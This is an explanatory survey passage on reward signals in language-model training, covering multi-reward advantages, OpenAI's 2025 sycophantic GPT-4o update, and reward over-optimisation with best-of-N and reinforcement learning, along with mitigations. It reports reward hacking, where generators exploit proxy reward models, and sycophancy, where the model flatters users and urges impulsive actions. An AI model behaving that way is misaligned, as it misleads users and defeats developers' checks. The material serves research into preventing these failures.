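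Putting reward components on a common range still doesn't guarantee that each has the intended influence on training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives format a weight of 0.2 in its total reward. If every report in a group has perfect format, each gets the same 0.2, subtracting the group average removes it, and format has no effect on that update.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then adding the advantages, as in the table's last column. The unsafe response then comes out slightly below average. Separate advantages also preserve distinctions that ordinary GRPO loses. If two responses earn totals of 0 and 1 from two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the totals were 0 and 2, although passing both tests is better than passing one. With separate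 advantages, the gap between the responses is twice as large for 0 and 2 as for 0 and 1. The method also rescales the totals across the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, computing a separate advantage for each reward instead of one for their total raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct format from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the models trained that way never learned the format.

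The relative difficulty of the rewarded goals also matters. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping responses to 4,000 tokens or fewer. Length is much easier to control than correctness. With equal weights, GRPO cut the share of over-long responses on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 85.6 to 2.1 percent, but accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long responses, which clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better than adjusting the weights.

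### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) connects the problem to the balance between rewards. It describes training with many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. The set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

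The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The resulting model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

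This is the company's own tentative diagnosis. Its account includes no weights or results for the individual changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward contributed. But the mechanism is plausible, because adding a reward can reduce the influence of an existing one even if the existing reward's nominal weight stays the same.

Before release, the model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was likely to share the new reward's bias towards agreeable answers. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called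 this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. It said it would change how it uses feedback in training to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

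### Where training still uses learned scores

Reward models trained on preferences were once the usual source of reward for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Recent training reports describe a smaller role for them. For mathematics and code, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that these rule-based checks have no learned parameters and give reproducible rewards, but work only when the criterion can be stated explicitly. Sun and van der Schaar point out that most tasks have no such rule.

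For those tasks, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges a response on each criterion, and the training program combines the results into one number. The generator still receives a single score, but developers can read and change the criteria behind it. But training then depends heavily on the judge's quality, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer, for example by penalising faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports work in which a mix of rubric and verifiable rewards did better than either alone.

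*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes the clearest break by dropping scalar reward models entirely. Its developers use rules and test cases for answers that are easy to check. For everything else they use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before judging it, guided by rubrics. The same model generates the answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. They report that this takes only a small set of human annotations.

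*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a generative reward model for open-ended tasks. This model compares each response with a fixed reference answer and is trained on preference pairs, with a loss similar to that of a scalar reward model.

For general conversation, GLM-5's developers combine rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which are trained to give a complete answer a single score. They found that outcome reward models are efficient and give low-variance rewards, but are more prone to reward hacking, in which the generator earns high scores through superficial patterns. Generative reward models are less prone to this, but their judgements vary more. They also need more computation because they have to write text. *AgentOmnia* (2026) identifies this computation as a main bottleneck in rubric-based training.

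After supervised fine-tuning, Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air for reasoning, coding, instruction following and several kinds of tool use, mostly with rewards from rules and tests. Only the eighth and last stage used a scalar Bradley–Terry reward model, an openly available one with 8 billion parameters. They put this stage last to give the generator less time to exploit the reward model's errors.

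The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. On prompts from HelpSteer3, a varied dataset with complex instructions, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model also couldn't reliably judge responses to prompts with complicated constraints or tool use. The developers settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older dataset with short responses. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, as judged by another language model, then rose from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. They also wanted the stage to make responses less harmful, but none of the benchmarks in their main results measures that.

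To keep responses short, the developers reduced the scores of over-long responses, but only when the raw score was positive. Because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the same excess length can lower a response's reward on one prompt but not on another. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF averaged −4.2 on this reward model, compared with 17.1 for those in another dataset the team considered. Subtracting the group average can't correct this, because the program applies the length penalty before it computes the advantages.

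## How over-optimisation arises and how it is measured

When selection or training pushes up a proxy reward, the true reward usually rises too at first, but it can later level off and then fall while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To guard against it, Rufus-Air's developers saved their scalar reward model for the last stage of training.

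To measure over-optimisation, researchers need two scores for every response: the proxy reward being optimised, and a better estimate of the true reward that has no influence on the optimisation. They compare the two at many levels of optimisation. Human judges could provide the second score, but scores at neighbouring levels differ so little that a reliable curve would need a very large number of judgements.

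### An experiment with a stand-in for human judges

Gao and colleagues avoided that cost in 2022 with their gold model, a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, either by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold reward during optimisation.

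With both methods, gold reward rose, peaked and fell. The researchers found that two short formulas fit the curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and let gold reward be 0 at the start. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

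Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for $N$ up to 1,000, about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to $N = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried did worse at larger distances. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

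The best-of-N curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an $N$ of about 1,400.

| N | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

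The first 64 draws bring 92 percent of the possible gain. Drawing far more samples than the peak requires does little harm here, because $d$ grows slowly with $N$. Gold reward would return to zero only at $d = 5$, which takes about 200 billion draws. If a better proxy halved $\beta$ to 0.1, the peak would move to $d = 5$, and no practical best-of-N system would reach it.

For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and has height $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, also invented, gold reward peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5, about 20 nats. The decline is also gentler. At twice the peak distance, the gain has fallen to zero under the best-of-N formula, whatever the coefficients, but by only 39 percent under the reinforcement-learning formula. However, training can reach such distances much more easily because it is not limited by the slow growth of $\ln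 N$.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxy models gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for every size and let only $\beta$ shrink as the proxy grew.

More training data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, every size improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The improvement came from new comparisons rather than longer training. Four passes through the same data gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass through four times as much data gave a much higher gold reward. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss comes from size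 or data.

The larger generator did not exploit the proxy faster, although the researchers had expected it to. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

A KL penalty let the generator reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but not a higher gold reward. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to training settings, so a KL penalty might do more under different ones. They ran all their other training experiments without a penalty.

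The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are more erratic. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From $N = 100$ to $N = 1{,}000$, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At $N = 30{,}000$, an answer about potholes won, with a gold reward of 0.55.

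The gold model is an imperfect estimate of what people want, and the experiment can't detect over-optimisation that exploits the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues add that two reward models may share errors that people don't make, so the curves might look different with human judges. Nearly all their results come from one set of instructions, though they saw similar curves on a second set.

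### The winner's curse

Part of the gap between proxy and true reward comes from selecting the highest-scoring response. In an auction where nobody knows an item's exact worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and therefore pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that best-of-N has the same problem, because the winning response usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it.

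The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the score is $S = R + \varepsilon$, where the true reward $R$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The average true reward of responses with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R)+\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If both variances are 1, half of any score is error on average. The winner of 16 draws has an average score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. For 1,000 draws, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate grows from 1.25 to 2.29, but the true reward also rises, and it continues to rise as $N$ increases. The winner's curse therefore explains why the winner's score overestimates its true reward, but it doesn't by itself explain why more selection would make responses worse.

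Gao and colleagues apply this argument to their own results and conclude that, because gold reward fell, the errors must have been of another kind. They attribute the errors mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy would learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. They had seen optimised generators write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

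### Errors that make the best scores misleading

Gui and colleagues worked out which kinds of error make best-of-N performance decline. A response can get a very high score because it is very good or because the error in its score is very large. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's score is the true reward plus a random error. For four kinds of error, the table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct.

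| Error | Score 1.5 | Score 3 | Score 10 | Limit at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct, 2 if wrong | 0.70 | 0.45 | under 0.001 | 0 |

At a score of 1.5 the four are hard to tell apart. At a score of 10 they couldn't be more different.

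To reach a score of 10, a wrong answer needs an error of 10, while a correct answer needs an error of only 9. If errors follow a normal distribution, an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. The tails of a Laplace distribution shrink exponentially. An error of 10 is 2.7 times less likely than an error of 9, just as an error of 3 is 2.7 times less likely than an error of 2, so above a score of 1, higher scores add no information. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so large errors remain fairly common. An error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely than an error of 9, and the ratio keeps falling towards 1 as errors grow. An extreme score is then almost no evidence that the answer is correct, and best-of-N does no better than picking at random.

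The general result depends on how fast the error's log density falls, $\psi(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_\varepsilon(t)$. If $\psi$ grows without limit as $t$ increases, the true reward of the winner approaches the best possible. If $\psi$ approaches a positive constant, the true reward levels off somewhere between the generator's average and the best possible. If $\psi$ falls to zero, the true reward returns to the generator's average. When answers are either right or wrong, the log-odds that the winner is right increase by the limit of $\psi$. That limit is 1 for the Laplace errors in the table, so a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73.

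These three results assume that true reward is bounded, that the error is added to it, and that the error doesn't depend on the response's quality. The last row of the table drops the third assumption. In that row, errors vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, so most of the very high scores belong to wrong answers. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but their spread depends on quality, best-of-N converges on the quality level with the widest spread. If the worst responses have the widest spread, best-of-N will select them given enough draws. This is the most worrying of the four cases, because there is no obvious reason why reward models would be equally accurate on good and bad responses.

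The researchers tested the theory in simulations with up to 512 draws and nine kinds of error. When true reward was spread evenly over a range, normal errors never caused it to decline. Heavy-tailed errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom always caused a decline, at all six levels of correlation between score and true reward. A higher correlation only delayed and reduced the decline. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in true reward from $N = 12$ to $N = 32$. With 30 degrees of freedom, the predicted decline had not begun by 512 draws.

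In another set of simulations, errors in the score were larger for worse responses. True reward declined in four of six settings, and in one of the four, best-of-512 did worse than random choice. In another of the four, the score still ranked responses with 83 percent accuracy, so a developer who tested only average accuracy would have had little warning of the decline.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

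Heavy-tailed error can also make reinforcement learning fail, even with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that under such error some generators reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. If the error is light-tailed, the best generator under the penalty can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is weakened.

A small calculation shows why the penalty fails. Suppose the chance that a response scores above $s$ is $1/s^2$ for any $s$ above 1, so that one response in a trillion scores above a million. If the generator is changed to give one of those responses once in every thousand requests, and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is over 1,000. Its divergence from the original is only 0.02 nats, so any ordinary penalty is negligible beside the reward. Yet 999 responses in 1,000 are the same as before,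 and the other may be nonsense. If scores were normally distributed, the top trillionth would begin about 7 standard deviations above the mean, and the same change would raise the average score by only 0.007 standard deviations, with the same divergence of 0.02 nats.

The calculation shows that such a generator exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues also adapted a search method to measure the tails of actual reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common in practice. Over-optimisation can also occur with light-tailed error. In the last row of the table above, all the errors are normal, and best-of-N still ends up selecting the wrong answers.

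### One peak or several

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under the theorem, true reward that has risen and then begun to fall will not rise again with further optimisation.

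They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that responses in the top 1 percent by score are good, with a true reward of 1, and so are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. All the others are bad, with a true reward of 0. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \big(0.9^N - 0.5^N\big) + \big(1 - 0.99^N\big).$$

This rises from 0.41 for a single response to 0.63 at $N = 3$. It then falls to 0.29 at $N = 25$, before rising again to 0.63 at $N = 100$ and continuing towards 1.

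Gui and colleagues prove a version with the right condition, which concerns $Q(u)$, the average true reward of responses at score quantile $u$. $Q$ determines the average true reward of best-of-N, and they show that as N grows, this average can't change direction more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, the average also has at most one peak, and once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help.

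The reason is clearest from the value of one extra draw:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

The new response matters only if it beats the current best. The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the current best lies below quantile $u$ and the new response lies above it. This weight is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the value of a 65th draw ($N = 64$) depends mostly on whether $Q$ is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile. As $N$ grows, the peak of the weight moves steadily towards higher quantiles and passes each turning point of $Q$ only once.

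The same reasoning limits what any experiment can establish. If $Q$ declines only in the top ten-thousandth of scores, best-of-64 reaches that region in 0.6 percent of requests, and its average will look normal. Gui and colleagues prove that a curve measured up to some $N$, however smooth, cannot rule out a decline at larger $N$.

Khalaf and colleagues looked for the rise and fall in true reward using a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. A 1.4-billion-parameter generator wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. The researchers trained proxies of only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with noise in 25 percent of the labels. In some of the noisy runs, true reward peaked and then fell. Proxies this small are useful for studying the effect, but not for estimating how often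 it occurs with the reward models that developers now use.

### How often it happens with real reward models

Gui and colleagues have the best evidence on that question so far, from the public pools of 32 responses per prompt. Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini generated the responses. The pools cover mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and precise instructions, with about 500 prompts each. All the answers can be checked automatically, so the true reward is whether an answer is correct. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which gives 65 combinations of reward model and task.

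A single pool of responses is enough to compute the whole best-of-N curve. Suppose a prompt has five responses that are, in order of increasing score, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. A random response is right with probability 0.40. In five of the ten possible pairs, the higher-scoring response is right, so best-of-2 is right with probability 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.40 for best-of-3, 0.20 for best-of-4 and 0 for best-of-5. Averaging such curves over hundreds of prompts removes most of the noise.

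In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as the pool as a whole. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. Only one of them, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, clearly showed the classic rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at $N = 2$ and dropping 5.9 percentage points by $N = 32$. In three others, accuracy fell from the first extra draw. By $N = 32$, it had fallen by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the thirteen models. The last two exceptions had smaller, less certain declines.

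These six reward models ranked programs poorly overall, not just at the top of the ranking. Their ranking accuracy on the programming task was between 39 and 54 percent, which is close to chance or worse. The wrong programs they scored highest looked polished. These were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more often had a written description of what the function did, but they less often included examples or checks. Results also depended on which model wrote the programs. The programs Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were better than average among Llama 3's programs but worse than average among Claude 3 Haiku's.

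The researchers also used four reward models to score a larger pool, with 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. When the models were given both question and answer, none produced a statistically clear decline in accuracy as $N$ grew. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers to the competition problems, accuracy peaked at $N = 4$ and was 6.0 points lower at $N = 256$. This may have happened because the answers were presented as if the user had written them, rather than because the question was missing. Accuracy didn't clearly fall when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder.

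Declines therefore look rare with current reward models at the values of $N$ that most services can afford, at least on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. This doesn't contradict the results of Gao and colleagues, who used much smaller proxies and up to 60,000 draws.

None of these pools tests safety, so we can't assume the low failure rate applies to safety scores. The theory does apply to them, since it holds for any true reward, and it gives some reason for concern. Safe replies to a harmful request tend to resemble each other, while harmful ones can take many forms, including fiction, code or polite professional advice. If a reward model's errors vary more on harmful replies, safety scores would belong to the worst of the four cases. Nobody measured this in these experiments. Average reward is also a poor way to detect rare dangerous responses. If their share rose from 1 in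 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the average on a scale from 0 to 1 would fall by only 0.004, which is several times smaller than the uncertainty in the declines measured here.

### Selection and training compared

Because best-of-N only picks among the original generator's responses, it can make any one of them at most $N$ times as likely. If one response in a million is dangerous and has the highest score of all, best-of-64 returns it for at most 64 requests in a million. Training has no such limit, so it can turn a one-in-a-million response into the usual reply.

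Wahi explains that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. The original generator could therefore have written any response that the trained model produces. Training turns a response that nobody would ever have seen into one that users see often.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimise. Divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of $N$ in best-of-N. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak.

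They conclude that KL divergence is a sound way to track one method but not to compare two. A generator that learned to use British instead of American spelling would diverge from the original without becoming any better or worse, while a small, targeted change could do a great deal of harm with little divergence. Wahi likewise argues that a method that stays close to the original generator is safe only if the reward model is accurate there.

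The effects of a reward model's errors also last longer after reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. With best-of-N, an overrated response affects one request, and a smaller $N$ immediately reduces the problem. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights, so the generator keeps producing the kind of response the reward model overrated, even if nobody uses the reward model again.

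## Limiting over-optimisation in practice

The simplest safeguard is to measure true reward on a sample and stop optimising where it peaks. This requires a held-out set of prompts not used to train the reward model, with several responses to each prompt and a trusted label for every response. The labels can come from people, a program that checks answers, or a judge model too expensive to run on every request.

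For best-of-N, the calculation from the earlier five-response example gives the whole curve from a pool of $K$ labelled responses per prompt. Suppose the responses are in order of increasing score and $c_j$ is the true reward of the $j$th. If the system draws $N$ of them at random, the average true reward of the winner is

$$\hat V(N) = \sum_{j=N}^{K} p_j\,c_j, \qquad p_j = \binom{j-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N}.$$

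Here $p_j$ is the probability of drawing the $j$th response together with $N-1$ lower-scoring ones. The developer averages the result over all prompts and picks the $N$ with the highest average. The curve ends at $N = K$, and extending it further would be guesswork.

A small set of prompts gives a rough curve. With 500 prompts and one right-or-wrong answer to each, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a dip of 2 points may be chance. Comparing values of $N$ on the same prompts reduces the noise. Rare harm is harder to detect. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses has a 61 percent chance of not appearing among 500. The highest point of a noisy curve also tends to overstate performance (the winner's curse), so developers need to check the chosen $N$ on prompts they did not use to choose it.

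### An audit of the top-ranked responses

Gui and colleagues built such a check into a procedure and tested it on their 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt. They split each task's prompts in half. On one half, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the accuracy of all 32. If the top four were at least as accurate, they kept $N = 32$. If not, they chose whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 worked best on that half. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

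Compared with always using best-of-32, this cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average. Nearly all of that came from the six Python-programming combinations with poor top-ranked responses, where the average gain was 9.2 points. For four of those six reward models, the best $N$ was 1. The audit was therefore mainly useful for identifying reward models that developers shouldn't use to choose programs.

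Developers need the labels to tell where a cap would help. When the researchers tried to predict this from the spread of the highest scores alone, they did no better than chance. The quality of the top-ranked programs also depended on the generator, so a developer who changes the generator needs to repeat the audit.

### Softer selection and how to tune it

Soft best-of-N trusts the score less without reducing the number of draws. It scores all $N$ candidates, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win:

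$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{\lambda r(x,y_j)}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In this invented example, the reward model slightly overrates the first of three responses:

| Response | Score | True reward | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
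| First | 2.0 | 0.3 | 33% | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Second | 1.8 | 0.9 | 33% | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 33% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

With $\lambda = 2$, soft selection does better than both random choice and best-of-3. But if the first two true rewards were swapped, making the first response the best, best-of-3 would achieve 0.90 and soft selection only 0.64. Soft selection beats best-of-3 only when the top scores are misleading often enough. It also returns the third response 3 percent of the time, although the reward model correctly ranked that response last, which would matter if the response were dangerous.

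Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They made true reward equal to the score except in the top 5 percent, where true reward fell as the score rose. From about $N = 50$ upward, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N. Gui and colleagues used real reward models, applied the formula to score quantiles instead of raw scores, and chose $\lambda$ on half the prompts. The average gain over best-of-32 was 0.68 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points on the six problem cases, almost the same as with the cap.

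Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, varies the number of draws instead. For each request, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, generates that many responses and returns the one with the highest score. Averaging the best-of-N density $Nu^{N-1}$ over the random $N$ gives the density of the winner's quantile:

$$p_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

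With $\mu = 15$, best-of-Poisson draws 16 responses on average. The winner's average quantile is 0.938 at a divergence of 1.78 nats, compared with 0.941 at 1.84 nats for best-of-16. For any $\mu$, the divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average quantile. Best-of-Poisson can therefore closely approximate a generator trained on score quantiles with a KL penalty, and a developer can change the strength of selection without retraining. It doesn't prevent over-optimisation by itself, because it still returns the highest-scoring draw. In the summarisation test, true reward rose and then fell as the average number of draws increased, as it did with best-of-N.

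HedgeTune is the same researchers' procedure for choosing $N$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$. It needs a sample of responses with both reward-model scores and true-reward labels. After converting the scores to quantiles, it looks for the setting at which a small increase would no longer change the average true reward. For best-of-N, differentiating the average with respect to $N$ gives the condition

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

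where $Q(u)$ is again the average true reward at quantile $u$. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that true reward and quantile have zero covariance among the returned responses. In other words, $\lambda$ should rise until the higher-scoring responses among those returned are no longer better than the lower-scoring ones.

The labelling only has to be done once, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a large reward model that is too slow for everyday use. In their tests with trained reward models, tuning recovered the peak in true reward. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the score. But HedgeTune assumes that true reward has at most one turning point. In the earlier example with good responses in two separate score ranges, the condition HedgeTune solves for holds near both the peak at $N = 3$ and the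 low point at $N = 25$. Plotting the whole curve with the same labels would show which one is the peak.

### Lowering scores that may be wrong

Pessimistic selection assumes that a high score may be an error, particularly for responses that the generator rarely writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a version that limits how much selection can favour any one response. Each response gets a weight

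$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-t}{\beta}\right),$$

where the developer sets $\beta$ and the system sets $t$ so that the weights of the $N$ candidates average 1. The system then draws a second batch, accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra draw.

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\beta = 0.2$. Then $t$ is 0.33 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33, so a response that scores 0.8 becomes 2.33 times as likely as it was under the original generator. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 6 at this $\beta$, however many responses the system draws. For best-of-N the limit is $N$, so it rises with each extra draw.

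Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the generator's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, best-of-N falls short of a good choice of responses by an amount proportional to about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with an ideal $N$, while the pessimistic method's shortfall is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. Cutting the error to an eighth would therefore cut the worst-case shortfall to about a quarter for best-of-N and to an eighth for the pessimistic method. The proof guarantees only a minimum true reward, so more draws can still lower the pessimistic method's true reward if it starts above that minimum. The best $\beta$ also depends on $\varepsilon$, which developers rarely know.

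In one experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) nevertheless consider the method too conservative, because it struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. Adam Block co-wrote both papers.

Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, taken partway through the reward model. They train it on ordinary responses from the generator, with no quality labels. It predicts the representations of familiar responses well and those of unusual ones badly, so its squared error measures unfamiliarity. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward score and returns the candidate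 with the highest result.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter generator and up to 512 draws. The second network was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems, then also tested on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by accuracy at $N = 512$, in percent.

| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
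|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model's score gave the best results. The researchers' example of an overrated wrong answer also did not follow the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rejecting badly formatted answers, which a simple program could also do.

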